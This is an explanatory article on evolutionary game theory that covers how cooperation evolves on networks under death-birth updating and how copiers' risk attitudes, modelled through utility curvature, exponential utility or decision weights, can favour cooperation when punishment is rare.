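# Risk attitudes and the evolution of cooperation on networks

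## Cooperation on networks and the benefit-to-cost ratio it needs

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when individuals copy others who do well. One of its central problems is cooperation, in which one individual bears a cost so that another benefits. Most models of cooperation on networks treat payoffs as known amounts, but real payoffs are often uncertain. For example, others may or may not punish a person who refuses to help, and two observers can value that gamble differently because one dislikes risk and the other seeks it. When do such differences in risk attitude affect cooperation?

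Risk attitudes can matter only where payoffs are uncertain, and how much they matter depends on who copies whom. In *Strategy evolution on networks under payoff uncertainty and risk preference*, Yu, Sheng and Wang (2026) measure how the distribution of risk attitudes over a network raises or lowers the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation needs. They compare it with the ratio that the same network requires when payoffs are certain, which two decades of earlier work had established.

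### The donation game

In the donation game, a cooperator pays a cost c to give another player a benefit b, and a defector pays and gives nothing. The benefit is larger than the cost. A player's payoff depends on both choices:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | b − c | −c |
| **Defect** | b | 0 |

A player earns exactly c more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player facing a cooperator earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating, and a player facing a defector earns 0 by defecting and loses 1 by cooperating. Yet two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn nothing, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) notes that mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium (the only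 pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone), although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

In a well-mixed population, where everyone interacts with everyone else, defectors earn more on average and cooperation dies out. The outcome can differ on a network because people interact with and copy only their neighbours.

### One step of death-birth updating

Ada, Ben, Cleo, Dan, Eve and Finn sit in a ring in that order, with Finn next to Ada. Ada, Ben and Cleo cooperate, and the other three defect. Each plays the donation game with both neighbours, again with b = 3 and c = 1, and earns the average of the two payoffs. Ben, whose neighbours both cooperate, earns 2. Ada and Cleo earn 0.5 each, Dan and Finn earn 1.5 each, and Eve earns 0.

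Under death-birth updating, a randomly chosen individual drops its strategy and copies a neighbour's, favouring neighbours who seem to do better. The chance of copying a given neighbour is proportional to that neighbour's fitness, 1 + δ × payoff, where δ is the strength of selection. The name comes from biology, where an individual dies and its neighbours' offspring compete for the empty site.

Suppose Dan is drawn and δ is 0.01. Dan's own payoff does not matter. Cleo has fitness 1.005 and Eve has fitness 1, so Dan copies Cleo, and becomes a cooperator, with probability 1.005/2.005, or about 50.1%. If Cleo is drawn instead, Cleo copies either Ben (fitness 1.02) or Dan (1.015), and so remains a cooperator with probability 1.02/2.035, which is also about 50.1%. If Ben or Eve is drawn, nothing changes, because each has the same strategy as both neighbours.

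Dan earns three times as much as Cleo, but the two never compete, because no one in the ring has both of them as neighbours. Competitors sit two steps apart, on either side of the person who is choosing. In both contests above, the cooperator earns b/2 − c more than the defector, and this difference is positive when b/c exceeds 2.

### Weak selection and fixation probability

The tilt away from 50% is tiny because the model assumes weak selection, meaning that payoffs influence copying only slightly. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) justifies this assumption by noting that the game is just one of many factors in an individual's success. Weak selection also makes exact formulas possible, because we can start from purely random copying (δ = 0) and add payoffs as a small correction. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*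 (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) points out that no general formula or efficient algorithm can exist for selection of arbitrary strength unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

How far the results hold beyond the weak-selection limit has to be tested. In simulations on networks of 100 nodes, Allen and colleagues found their formula highly accurate when cooperating reduced fitness by 2.5%. Stronger selection can produce a qualitatively different outcome. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) shows this on a lattice of 10,000 individuals playing a related game. Under weak selection one strategy soon takes over, but when selection is ten times stronger, cooperators and defectors coexist in shifting patches.

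Without mutation, a weak-selection process ends with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting. The fixation probability is the chance that a population of defectors with one randomly placed cooperator ends up all cooperating. If copying were purely random, this probability would be 1/N in a population of N, because everyone's strategy would eventually come from one of the starting individuals, and the cooperator has a 1/N chance of being that individual. Selection favours cooperation when the fixation probability exceeds 1/N.

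Selection favours cooperation if a lone cooperator's fixation probability exceeds the neutral value, which is a modest standard. For a network of 100 people with four neighbours each, a cost of 1 and selection strength δ = 0.01, the formula of Allen and colleagues gives a fixation probability of about 1.2% when the benefit b is 6 and just under 0.9% when b is 3. The neutral value is 1%, so selection favours cooperation when b is 6, although a lone cooperator still fails almost 99 times in 100.

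### The critical ratio when everyone has k neighbours

The critical benefit-to-cost ratio, (b/c)*, is the value of b/c at which selection changes direction. McAvoy and Allen (2019), in *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection*, state that weak selection raises the fixation probability of cooperators if and only if (b/c)* is positive and b/c exceeds it. They caution that this ratio is not enough to compare two networks, because it doesn't measure how much selection changes the fixation probability.

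The best-known result, from Ohtsuki and colleagues, is for large networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours, or degree, k. Selection favours cooperation on these networks if b/c > k, so cooperation needs a lower benefit-to-cost ratio when individuals have fewer neighbours.

The reason is that cooperators cluster. People copy their neighbours, so cooperators come to sit next to cooperators, and this local arrangement settles much faster than the overall share of cooperators changes. With k = 4 and 10% of the population cooperating, the equations in the supplement by Ohtsuki and colleagues imply that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates with probability 40%, and a defector's neighbour with probability about 7%. When a cooperator and a defector compete for the same vacant site, each has k − 1 other neighbours, and the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperator among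 them. The cooperator therefore receives one extra benefit b but bears a cost c for each of its k neighbours, so its total payoff is higher by b − ck, which is positive when b/c > k. Without clustering, the cooperator would not receive the extra b, and its payoff would be lower than the defector's by ck however large the benefit was.

Chen and colleagues confirmed the role of clustering by varying the cooperators' starting positions. Placing a second cooperator next to the first lowers the critical ratio, but placing cooperators at least three steps apart never lowers it below the value for a lone cooperator. Placement has a strong effect in small networks, but the effect fades as networks grow and the ratio approaches k for any starting arrangement.

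Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the rule on networks of 100 and 500 nodes, using a million simulated runs for each fixation probability. A benefit-to-cost ratio above k was necessary but not quite sufficient, though the required ratio was closer to k in the larger networks. The rule also worked tolerably on networks whose members differ in degree, using the average degree as k, but it worked less well when degrees varied widely.

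The required ratio depends heavily on the copying rule. If the chosen individual may also keep its own strategy, in proportion to its own fitness, the requirement rises to k + 2. Under birth-death updating, an individual reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. Adjacent individuals such as Cleo and Dan then compete directly at the edge of a cluster, and Dan wins. *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks* (2026) restates the result that, at weak selection, birth-death updating blocks cooperation on every network where all individuals have the same degree and all ties are equally strong. Yu and colleagues use death-birth updating, so their results on risk start from the rule more favourable to cooperation.

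### Finite populations and negative ratios

Taylor, Day and Wild (2007), in *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph*, replaced the large-network approximation with an exact condition for highly symmetric networks of any size, and a later proof by Chen extended it to every network in which all nodes have degree k:

(b/c)* = (N − 2) / (N/k − 2)

For N = 100 and k = 4, the formula gives 98/23, or about 4.26, slightly above k. Smaller populations need a higher ratio. With three neighbours each, Taylor and colleagues calculate a ratio of 3.4 for 36 individuals and 6 for 10. On the ring of six, the formula gives 4, twice the value for a very long ring. Cooperation there has to start from a single cooperator, who earns −1 while the competitors two steps away earn 0. In a short ring, such early losses make up more of the path to fixation.

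Raising the degree while holding the population at 100 shows what happens as a network fills up with ties:

| Neighbours per person (k) | (b/c)* for N = 100 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.04 |
| 4 | 4.26 |
| 10 | 12.25 |
| 20 | 32.7 |
| 40 | 196 |
| 50 | infinite |
| 99 (everyone) | −99 |

When each person has at least half the population as neighbours, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. The last row is the well-mixed population, or complete graph, where k = N − 1. The denominator is then −(N − 2)/(N − 1), and the ratio is −(N − 1).

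A negative critical ratio means that selection can favour spite, which is harming others at a cost to oneself, rather than cooperation. In the formula, spite has a negative b and a positive c, and selection favours it when b/c is below the critical ratio. Among 100 well-mixed people, for example, selection favours spite with a cost of 1 only if the harm exceeds 99.

The threshold of −(N − 1) arises because a cooperator helps everyone except herself. With averaged payoffs, cooperating lowers her own payoff by c and raises each of the N − 1 others' by b/(N − 1), so her payoff relative to each of theirs changes by −c − b/(N − 1). This change is negative for every positive b. It is positive only when b < −(N − 1)c, which means that her action harms each of the others by more than c. The total harm required therefore grows without limit as the population grows.

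### Any network, and the star

Real networks mix people with many ties and people with few. Allen and colleagues found the critical ratio for all of them, including networks whose ties differ in strength:

(b/c)* = t₂ / (t₃ − t₁)

In the formula, tₙ is the expected total time for which the individuals at the two ends of a random walk of n steps along the network's ties have different strategies, if copying is purely random. The formula compares a cooperator with a competitor two steps away. The cooperator always bears the cost, while the competitor bears it only when it also cooperates, so t₂ measures the cooperator's extra cost. The cooperator receives help from individuals one step away, and the competitor receives it from its own neighbours, who are three steps away from the cooperator. The difference t₃ − t₁ therefore measures how much more help the cooperator gets. Clustering makes this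 difference large, which lowers the critical ratio.

Allen and colleagues computed the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation needs on 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 nodes. It was positive in 71% of them, and every positive value exceeded the network's average degree. But the ratio can be lower than the average degree on other networks. When they joined the centres of many large stars to one another, it fell to 3/2 with an average degree of 2. The number of equations grows with the square of the population, which limits the size of network the method can handle in practice. The largest network that Wang and colleagues found in the literature had about 5,000 nodes.

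A single star, in which many leaves are tied only to one hub, is the opposite extreme. Every walk of one or three steps leads from hub to leaf or from leaf to hub, so t₃ equals t₁ and the critical ratio is infinite. A leaf can copy only the hub, so competition occurs only among leaves, when the hub updates. All leaves receive the same help from the hub, so a cooperating leaf differs from a defecting one only in that it loses c, and no value of b can make up for that. Harming others brings no relative advantage either, so selection favours neither cooperation nor spite.

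Small changes to the network can make cooperation possible. For example, joining two large stars at their hubs lowers the required ratio from infinity to 5/2. Yu and colleagues instead keep the network fixed and change how people value uncertain payoffs. They begin with the complete graph and the star, the two networks where no benefit is large enough for cooperation to evolve when payoffs are certain.

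## What a risk attitude is and how models represent it

In the ring of six, Dan chose between two neighbours whose payoffs were fixed. Suppose instead that one neighbour, a cooperator, earns a sure 8, while the other, a defector, earns 10 but has a 25% chance of a punishment that cuts the payoff to 4. The defector earns 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5 on average, so the defector seems to be doing better if Dan compares averages. But if Dan dislikes risk, the cooperator may seem to be doing better, even though the payoffs are the same.

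### Risk aversion, neutrality and risk seeking

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed payoff that a person values as much as the gamble. HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* uses this value to define three risk attitudes. For any gamble, a risk-averse person's certainty equivalent is below the gamble's average payoff, a risk-neutral person's equals it, and a risk-seeking person's is above it. The average payoff minus the certainty equivalent is the risk premium, the most a person would give up to avoid the risk.

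Dan favours the cooperator only if his certainty equivalent for the defector's gamble is below 8, which means a risk premium above 0.5. Someone with a risk premium of 0.3 is also risk-averse but still favours the defector.

This definition compares a gamble only with a sure payoff. The economist Michèle Cohen calls it weak risk aversion and contrasts it with strong risk aversion, which means disliking any change that spreads a gamble's outcomes further apart without altering their average. The difference can matter when both neighbours' payoffs are uncertain. The two definitions are equivalent in expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, but not in every alternative to it.

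### A curved utility function

In expected utility theory, a person values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes:

V = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of payoff xᵢ, and u converts payoffs into utility. The person is risk-averse if u is concave, which means each extra unit of payoff adds less utility than the one before. They are risk-neutral if u is linear and risk-seeking if u is convex.

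The utility function u(x) = √x is concave, so a copier with this utility is risk-averse. The defector's gamble is worth 0.75 × √10 + 0.25 × √4, or about 2.87, and squaring this gives a certainty equivalent of about 8.25. That is more than 8, so the copier still favours the defector.

For small gambles, the risk premium is roughly half the variance multiplied by −u″/u′, the Arrow–Pratt measure of how sharply utility curves. The variance of the defector's payoff is 6.75. With square-root utility, the measure at payoff x is 1/(2x), or about 0.06 near the average payoff, so the approximation gives a premium of 0.2, compared with the exact premium of 0.25. The measure is twice as high for logarithmic utility, which lowers the certainty equivalent to 7.95, just enough for the copier to favour the cooperator.

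A utility function can also curve in different directions over different ranges. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage used such a function in 1948 to explain why the same person might buy both insurance and lottery tickets. A similar bend can arise when someone needs a minimum amount to survive.

Not everyone agrees that the curvature of a utility function represents an attitude to risk. Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, retells a story about a professional gambler who chooses one copy of a book for certain over a coin flip for three copies or none. An expected utility theorist concludes that the gambler is risk-averse. The gambler replies that a second copy of the same book is useless. Maurice Allais, an early critic of the theory, argued that a dislike of risk is separate from how much one values additional wealth. Defenders of the theory reject this distinction because,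 they argue, a utility function only represents a person's choices and isn't meant to explain them.

### Exponential utility

Nakamura (2019), in *Rare Third-Party Punishment Promotes Cooperation in Risk-Averse Social Learning Dynamics*, gives copiers a utility with one adjustable parameter, β:

U = (1/β) log E[exp(βR)]

R is the uncertain payoff and E denotes the average. A negative β means risk aversion and a positive β means risk seeking. As β approaches zero, U approaches the average payoff. When β is small, the formula is close to

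U ≈ E[R] + (β/2) Var[R]

so a risk-averse copier subtracts a penalty proportional to the variance.

With β = −0.5, the defector's gamble is worth −2 × log(0.75e⁻⁵ + 0.25e⁻²), or about 6.5, so this copier clearly favours the cooperator. The formula is a special case of expected utility, with u(x) = −exp(−0.5x) and the result converted back into units of payoff. This utility function has an Arrow–Pratt measure of 0.5 at every payoff. The two copiers disagree because this is more than eight times the measure for square-root utility at payoffs near 8.5.

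The mean-plus-variance approximation gives 6.8 instead of the exact 6.5. It is more accurate for milder attitudes (8.16 against an exact 8.13 when β is −0.1), but it doesn't account for whether the unlikely outcome is bad or good. For example, a gamble that pays 7 with probability 0.75 and 13 with probability 0.25 has the same average (8.5) and variance (6.75) as the defector's gamble, so the approximation gives 6.8 for both. The exact formula gives 7.5 for this gamble, where the unlikely outcome is a high payoff, and 6.5 for the defector's, where it is a punishment.

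### Decision weights

Dan could also value each unit of payoff equally and still dislike risk, by giving the bad outcome more weight than its probability. In rank-dependent utility, which Wakker (1994), in *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, develops as a way of keeping the two motives apart, we order the outcomes from best to worst and calculate

V = w₁u(x₁) + w₂u(x₂) + … + wₙu(xₙ)

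wᵢ = φ(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − φ(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁)

The function φ transforms the probability of getting a given outcome or anything better. It rises from φ(0) = 0 to φ(1) = 1. The first weight is φ(p₁), and the weights add up to one. If φ(p) = p, each weight equals the true probability and the model reduces to expected utility.

If φ(0.75) = 0.625, the payoff of 10 has a decision weight of 0.625 and the payoff of 4 has the remaining 0.375. With u(x) = x, the gamble is then worth 0.625 × 10 + 0.375 × 4 = 7.75, so this copier favours the cooperator. In the network model of Yu and colleagues, a copier with risk preference A = −0.5 uses this weight.

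Earlier theories transformed each probability separately, which can produce absurd choices when there are more than two outcomes. For example, a copier who gives a weight of 0.375 to any outcome with probability 0.25 would value a gamble that pays 7.9, 7.8, 7.7 or 7.6 with equal probability at 11.6. The copier would then prefer the gamble to a sure 8, even though every payoff is lower than 8. Transforming cumulative probabilities prevents this.

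Because the model ranks outcomes, an outcome's decision weight can change suddenly when its rank changes. For example, if the punished payoff rose from slightly below 10 to slightly above it, it would become the better outcome, and with φ(0.25) = 0.125 its weight would drop from 0.375 to 0.125. Wakker calls this sudden change ad hoc and considers it the model's main weakness.

Utility and weights are separate, so they can have opposite effects on risk attitude. According to *Risk Perception, Risk Attitude, and Decision*, diminishing marginal utility can coexist with a weakly risk-seeking attitude. For example, a copier with square-root utility who gives the punishment a weight of only 0.125 values the defector's gamble at 9.1, well above its average.

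### Where the representations disagree

| Copier | Value of the defector's gamble | Favours | Favours the cooperator if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 8.5 | Defector | never |
| Square-root utility | 8.25 | Defector | the exponent is below about 0.08 instead of 0.5 |
| Exponential utility, β = −0.5 | 6.5 | Cooperator | β is below about −0.13 |
| Decision weight 0.375 | 7.75 | Cooperator | the weight is above 1/3 |

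The copiers in the table choose differently because their risk aversion differs in strength, since each representation can produce either choice. Other differences between the representations remain whatever parameter values we use.

One difference between the models is how they respond to the scale of payoffs. If we measure payoffs in units ten times larger, 10, 4 and 8 become 1, 0.4 and 0.8. The copiers with square-root utility and decision weights choose as before, but the exponential copier, with β still at −0.5, now values the gamble at 0.83 and favours the defector. A value of β therefore means little unless we also know the size of the payoffs.

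Adding a constant to every payoff has the opposite effect. If everyone receives an extra 100, the risk premium stays the same under exponential utility and decision weights, but falls from 0.25 to less than 0.02 under square-root utility. In the donation game, a cooperator surrounded by defectors earns −c, which has no real square root, so a modeller using square-root utility has to add a baseline payoff first. The size of that baseline changes how risk-averse the copiers are.

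The representations also disagree when we add the same risk to both options. Suppose a storm has a 50% chance of leaving each neighbour with 4, whatever they would otherwise have earned. The cooperator then earns 8 or 4 with equal probability, and the defector earns 10 with probability 37.5% and 4 with probability 62.5%. Under expected utility, anyone who favoured the cooperator before the storm still does. This follows from the independence axiom, which says that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change the preference between them.

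Decision weights can break the independence axiom. For a copier with A = −0.5, the formula of Yu and colleagues gives the payoff of 4 a weight of 0.75 in the cooperator's case and 0.8125 in the defector's. The cooperator is then worth 5 and the defector 5.125, so the copier switches to the defector. Okasha notes that experiments have found that people also violate the axiom systematically. When he was writing in 2011, none of the theories designed to accommodate these violations had won wide acceptance.

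### Risk level, ambiguity, risk dominance and noise

The level of risk in an environment is different from people's attitude to it. If the chance of punishment rises from 25% to 40%, the defector's average payoff falls to 7.6 and even a risk-neutral copier favours the cooperator. Much of the literature on cooperation uses "risk" to mean the level of risk in the environment. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* (Abou Chakra and Traulsen, 2012) describes a dilemma in which a group must reach a common target or risk losing everything, and each member is tempted to let the others contribute. The risk is the probability of that loss.

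Choices alone may not reveal whether they result from a person's risk attitude or from the level of risk the person perceives. A risk-averse copier who knows that the chance of punishment is 25%, but gives it a weight of 0.375, values the gamble at 7.75. A risk-neutral copier who wrongly believes that the chance is 37.5% values it the same.

Ambiguity differs from risk in that the probabilities are unknown, a distinction that *Variation in primate decision making* also draws. Suppose Dan knows only that the chance of punishment is between 0 and 50%. If he assumes the worst, he values defection at 7 and favours the cooperator, even if he is neutral towards gambles with known odds. In the model of Yu and colleagues, everyone knows the probability of punishment, so there is no ambiguity. In *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty*, Zhou, Han and colleagues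 (2026) instead make the risk of collective failure uncertain. They add a strategy whose players adapt to what they can infer about the game, and find that selection favours it especially when observation reduces payoffs only slightly.

In a coordination game with two options, a strategy is **risk-dominant** if it earns more on average than the other against a partner who is equally likely to choose either. Suppose two hunters earn 7 each if they hunt a stag together, a lone stag hunter earns 0, and hunting hare pays 3 whatever the other does. Hunting stag is risk-dominant because it averages 3.5. Despite the name, this calculation assumes risk-neutral players. A hunter with square-root utility would value the same 50–50 gamble at only 1.75, less than the 3 from hare, and would hunt hare.

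**Noise in copying.** The strength of selection, δ, determines how reliably people copy the neighbour they think is doing better. In the model of Yu and colleagues, a copier with one neighbour of each type picks the cooperator with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−δ(v_C − v_D)))

where v_C and v_D are the copier's valuations of the two neighbours. With δ = 1, a risk-neutral copier picks the cooperator 38% of the time and a copier with a decision weight of 0.375 does so 56% of the time. With δ = 0.01, these figures become 49.9% and 50.1%. More noise brings both closer to 50% but never takes either past it, whereas a change in risk attitude can reverse which neighbour the copier favours.

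### The copier's attitude and the strategy's own risk

Under death-birth updating, risk attitude matters when someone judges their neighbours. A defector who is exposed to punishment may still favour cooperators when choosing whom to copy. A defector can also look successful to one neighbour and unsuccessful to another. Yu and colleagues therefore give each pair of neighbours its own valuation, which depends on the payoff of the person being judged and the risk attitude of the person judging.

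Other models call people "risk-averse" if their strategy is safe. In *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation*, Hintze, Olson and colleagues (2013) simulate agents that each inherit a probability χ. An agent receives a payoff of 1/χ with probability χ and nothing otherwise, so every gamble has an average payoff of 1. They call an agent risk-averse if χ is above 0.5. No agent evaluates another agent's gamble, so when risk aversion spreads in their simulations, safer gambles are spreading. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *The Increased Risk of Joint Venture Promotes Social Cooperation*, similarly describe risk-averse individuals as those who tend to live on their own instead of joining a risky group project. Results about such agents can help explain where risk aversion comes from, but they don't show what happens when risk-averse people choose whom to copy.

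A population can behave as if it had a risk attitude even when none of its members has one. Suppose half the population uses a safe strategy with fitness 1, and the other half uses a risky one whose fitness is 1.5 in good times and 0.5 in bad times, with equal probability. Good and bad times affect all users of the risky strategy at once. If people copy in proportion to fitness, they choose the risky strategy 60% of the time in good times and 33% in bad times. The average is about 47%, less than the strategy's initial 50% share, although both strategies have the same average fitness. The risky strategy gains less in good times than it loses in bad times because its successful users compete with one another to be copied.

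Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments*, separate this effect from a second one, caused by the shape of the function that converts payoff into fitness. A concave function favours steady payoffs and a convex one favours variable payoffs, just as a curved utility function does. The widely used exponential function, exp(s × payoff), where s is the strength of selection, is convex, so models that use it include a slight preference for risk.

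These effects are small when selection is weak. Wang, Su and colleagues find that fluctuations matter only if they are roughly 1/√s times as large as ordinary payoffs, where s is the strength of selection, or ten times as large when s is 0.01. In the model of Yu and colleagues, risk attitudes can matter without such large fluctuations. Copiers adjust for risk before the model scales the result by s, so a half-unit difference due to risk attitude affects copying as much as a half-unit difference in payoff.

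## Why risk aversion can favour cooperation

In a large well-mixed population, a defector in the donation game earns c more than a cooperator on average, so people who compare averages tend to copy defectors. Risk aversion can reverse this if three premises hold:

1. Defection has the more variable payoff.
2. Copiers mark down variable payoffs.
3. The markdown is larger than defection's average advantage.

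The mean-plus-variance approximation to exponential utility combines these premises in one condition. Let g = −β, so that a positive g means risk aversion. A copier then values cooperation at E_C − (g/2)V_C and defection at E_D − (g/2)V_D, where E is the average payoff and V is its variance. Cooperation looks better when

E_C − E_D > (g/2)(V_C − V_D)

For Dan's choice between a sure 8 and a gamble with an average of 8.5 and a variance of 6.75, the condition becomes −0.5 > −3.375g, so he favours the cooperator if g is above about 0.15, close to the exact limit of 0.13.

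Whether risk aversion favours cooperation depends on the sign of V_C − V_D. If defection's payoff varies more, the right-hand side falls as g rises, and cooperation can look better despite a lower average payoff. If cooperation's payoff varies more, as in the stag hunt, risk aversion makes cooperation look worse. If the variances are equal, the condition does not depend on g.

The condition is an approximation and can fail badly when payoffs vary a lot. Suppose g = 1 and the choice is between a sure payoff of 1 and an even chance of 10 or 2. The gamble has a mean of 6 and a variance of 16, so its value under the condition is 6 − 16/2 = −2, and the sure payoff ranks higher. Anyone who prefers more to less would take the gamble, since both of its possible payoffs exceed 1, and the exact exponential formula always ranks it higher.

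### Which choice has the more variable payoff

Even without punishment, a player who doesn't know what the partner will do faces a gamble. If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator in the donation game earns b − c with probability x and −c otherwise, while a defector earns b or 0 with the same probabilities. Each strategy's two outcomes differ by b, so both have a payoff variance of x(1 − x)b². Uncertainty about the partner therefore gives a risk-averse copier no reason to favour either strategy.

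Other prisoner's dilemmas don't have this balance. *The role of game riskiness on the expectation-cooperation link in social dilemmas* (2024) calls a prisoner's dilemma "more-risky" if cooperating has the larger variance in payoff and "less-risky" if defecting does. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the partner gets 0. Meeting a defector instead of a cooperator lowers a cooperator's payoff by 3 but a defector's by only 2, so cooperation is riskier. If each player got only 0.5 when both defected, the defector's payoff would fall by 3.5 and defection would be riskier.

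Random punishment tips the donation game towards the less-risky kind. If an authority fines each defector an amount F with probability z, whatever the partner did, defection's average payoff falls by zF and its variance rises by z(1 − z)F². The condition for cooperation to look better is then

zF + (g/2)z(1 − z)F² > c

The benefit b is missing because cooperators and defectors receive it equally often in a well-mixed population. With c = 1, F = 3 and z = 0.2, the average fine is 0.6, too small to deter a risk-neutral copier. A copier with g = 1 adds a markdown of 0.72, and the total of 1.32 exceeds the cost c. The markdown disappears if punishment is certain, because a defector who always pays the fine faces no risk from it.

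### Why copiers might mark down variable payoffs

Most models assume that copiers are risk-averse, but shocks shared by all users of a strategy can have the same effect, as in the earlier example of good and bad times. Hofbauer and Imhof (2009), in *Time averages, recurrence and transience in the stochastic replicator dynamics*, analyse such shocks in a model where payoffs are growth rates. In the long run, selection acts as if each strategy's payoff were lower by half its variance, the same reduction as when g = 1.

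Variance lowers long-run growth because growth compounds. For example, a group that grows by 50% and then shrinks by 50% ends at 75% of its original size, although its average growth rate is zero. *Stochastic Replicator Dynamics Subject to Markovian Switching* (2014) points out that a difference in variance can make a dominated strategy dominant. In a donation game with a cost of 1 and steady payoffs for cooperators, cooperation would become dominant only if the variance of defectors' payoffs were above 2.

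Kroumi and Lessard (2023), in *Evolutionary game with stochastic payoffs in a finite island model*, find the same tendency in a population divided into many small groups, some of which die out and are replaced by migrants. A strategy's fixation probability generally rises when its own payoffs vary less or its rival's vary more, and this can give cooperation a higher fixation probability than defection. A difference in payoff variance between cooperators and defectors has a stronger effect when groups die out less often, because group members are then more closely related.

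However, this kind of markdown depends on details of the model. Hofbauer and Imhof show that modelling the random shocks with the Stratonovich integral, another standard method in continuous time, adds half the variance back to each payoff and exactly cancels the markdown. Wang, Su and colleagues find that shared shocks have no effect when people update by comparing themselves with one other person. The markdown also disappears if an authority fines defectors independently of one another, because their luck averages out in a large population. In that case, any markdown has to come from how copiers value the gamble.

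### How rare punishment can be

In earlier models, punishment had to be frequent to sustain cooperation, but in laboratory studies, people who punished frequently did worse than those who rarely punished. Nakamura therefore asked whether rare punishment could sustain cooperation among risk-averse people, and calculated when their aversion to the risk of being punished outweighs defection's higher average payoff.

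In the model, an infinite, well-mixed population plays a weak prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector who meets a cooperator earns T > 1, and every other payoff is 0. An outside authority observes each game with probability z and fines defectors F. Everyone has the same risk attitude, and the strategy with the higher utility spreads.

Suppose everyone cooperates and a few defectors appear. The defectors almost always meet cooperators, so they earn T − F with probability z and T otherwise, while cooperators earn a sure 1. If people are risk-neutral, defectors fail to spread when T − zF is less than 1, or when z exceeds (T − 1)/F. With exponential utility, a defector's payoff is instead worth

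u_D = (1/β) log[z e^(β(T−F)) + (1 − z)e^(βT)]

Taking e^(βT) outside the brackets gives

u_D = T + (1/β) log[1 − z(1 − e^(−βF))]

Cooperation is stable when this is less than 1. Setting it equal to 1 and solving for z gives the threshold

z* = (1 − e^(−β(T−1))) / (1 − e^(−βF))

As β approaches zero, z* approaches the risk-neutral value. With T = 2, the authority must observe at least the following share of games:

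| Fine F | Risk-averse (β = −1) | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.004 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.00008 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

When the fine is 3 and the authority observes 9% of games, a defector among cooperators still earns 1.73 on average, compared with 1 for a cooperator. Risk-averse copiers mark the defector's payoff down by 0.73, which is just enough to remove the advantage. The mean-plus-variance condition gives a threshold of 15% instead of 9% because it doesn't account for the fact that the fine is an unlikely bad outcome.

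Larger fines help much more when people are risk-averse. Doubling the fine from 3 to 6 halves the risk-neutral threshold but divides the risk-averse one by about 21, since the threshold shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(βF). Among risk-seeking people, larger fines soon stop helping. Even an enormous fine can only reduce the fined outcome's contribution to the exponential average to zero, and defectors still have a chance of earning T without a fine. With β = 1 and T = 2, defection therefore remains attractive, however large the fine, unless the authority observes more than 63% of games.

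Risk aversion can't make up for a fine that is too small. If F is less than T − 1, a defector earns more than 1 even after paying the fine, so defectors invade however risk-averse people are.

### Whom the authority punishes

If z is below the threshold, defectors spread and start to meet one another. The authority then has to decide what to do when both players defect. Nakamura compares fining all defectors, fining one of the two at random as a warning, and fining only defectors who exploited a cooperator.

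With T = 2 and F = 1, defectors can invade at any z below 1, whatever people's risk attitude. When the authority observes 30% of games, the model gives these stable outcomes:

| Risk attitude | Cooperators if it fines all | Cooperators if it fines one | Fines per observed game (all / one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse (β = −1) | 76% | 61% | 0.48 / 0.62 |
| Risk-neutral | 30% | 18% | 1.40 / 0.97 |
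| Risk-seeking (β = 1) | 5% | 3% | 1.89 / 1.00 |

The two strategies coexist because each does better when it is rare. A defector among cooperators earns 2, perhaps minus a small fine. Among defectors, neither strategy earns anything from the game, but only a defector risks a fine. If the authority fines only those who exploit cooperators, defectors no longer risk a fine when they meet each other, and they take over completely whenever z is below the threshold.

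Fining every defector deters so many risk-averse people from defecting that the authority ends up imposing fewer fines. Nakamura finds that this policy becomes the cheaper one once z exceeds about 0.15 for people with β = −1, compared with about 0.59 for risk-neutral people.

In the donation game, an authority can't produce a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors. Nakamura explains that a lone cooperator among defectors loses c instead of breaking even, so a small risk of punishment for the defectors isn't enough for cooperation to spread. If the authority fines all defectors, cooperation takes over above the threshold and disappears below it. The threshold has the same form as before, with c in place of T − 1, so c = 1 and F = 3 again give thresholds of 0.09, 0.33 and 0.67 for the three attitudes.

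When both players defect, fining only one of them at random halves each player's risk of a fine. This doubles the observation threshold above which cooperators can invade a population of defectors. At observation rates between 9% and 18%, a risk-averse population keeps whichever strategy it starts with. If the authority fines only defectors who exploit cooperators, a population of defectors pays no fines, and a lone cooperator can't spread at any z.

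### When punishers have to evolve

Small societies may have no outside authority, so Nakamura also lets punishers compete with ordinary cooperators and defectors. Two people play the weak prisoner's dilemma while a third watches. If the observer is a punisher, each defector they punish loses 3 and the punisher loses 1. People mostly copy successful strategies, but 1% of the time they switch at random.

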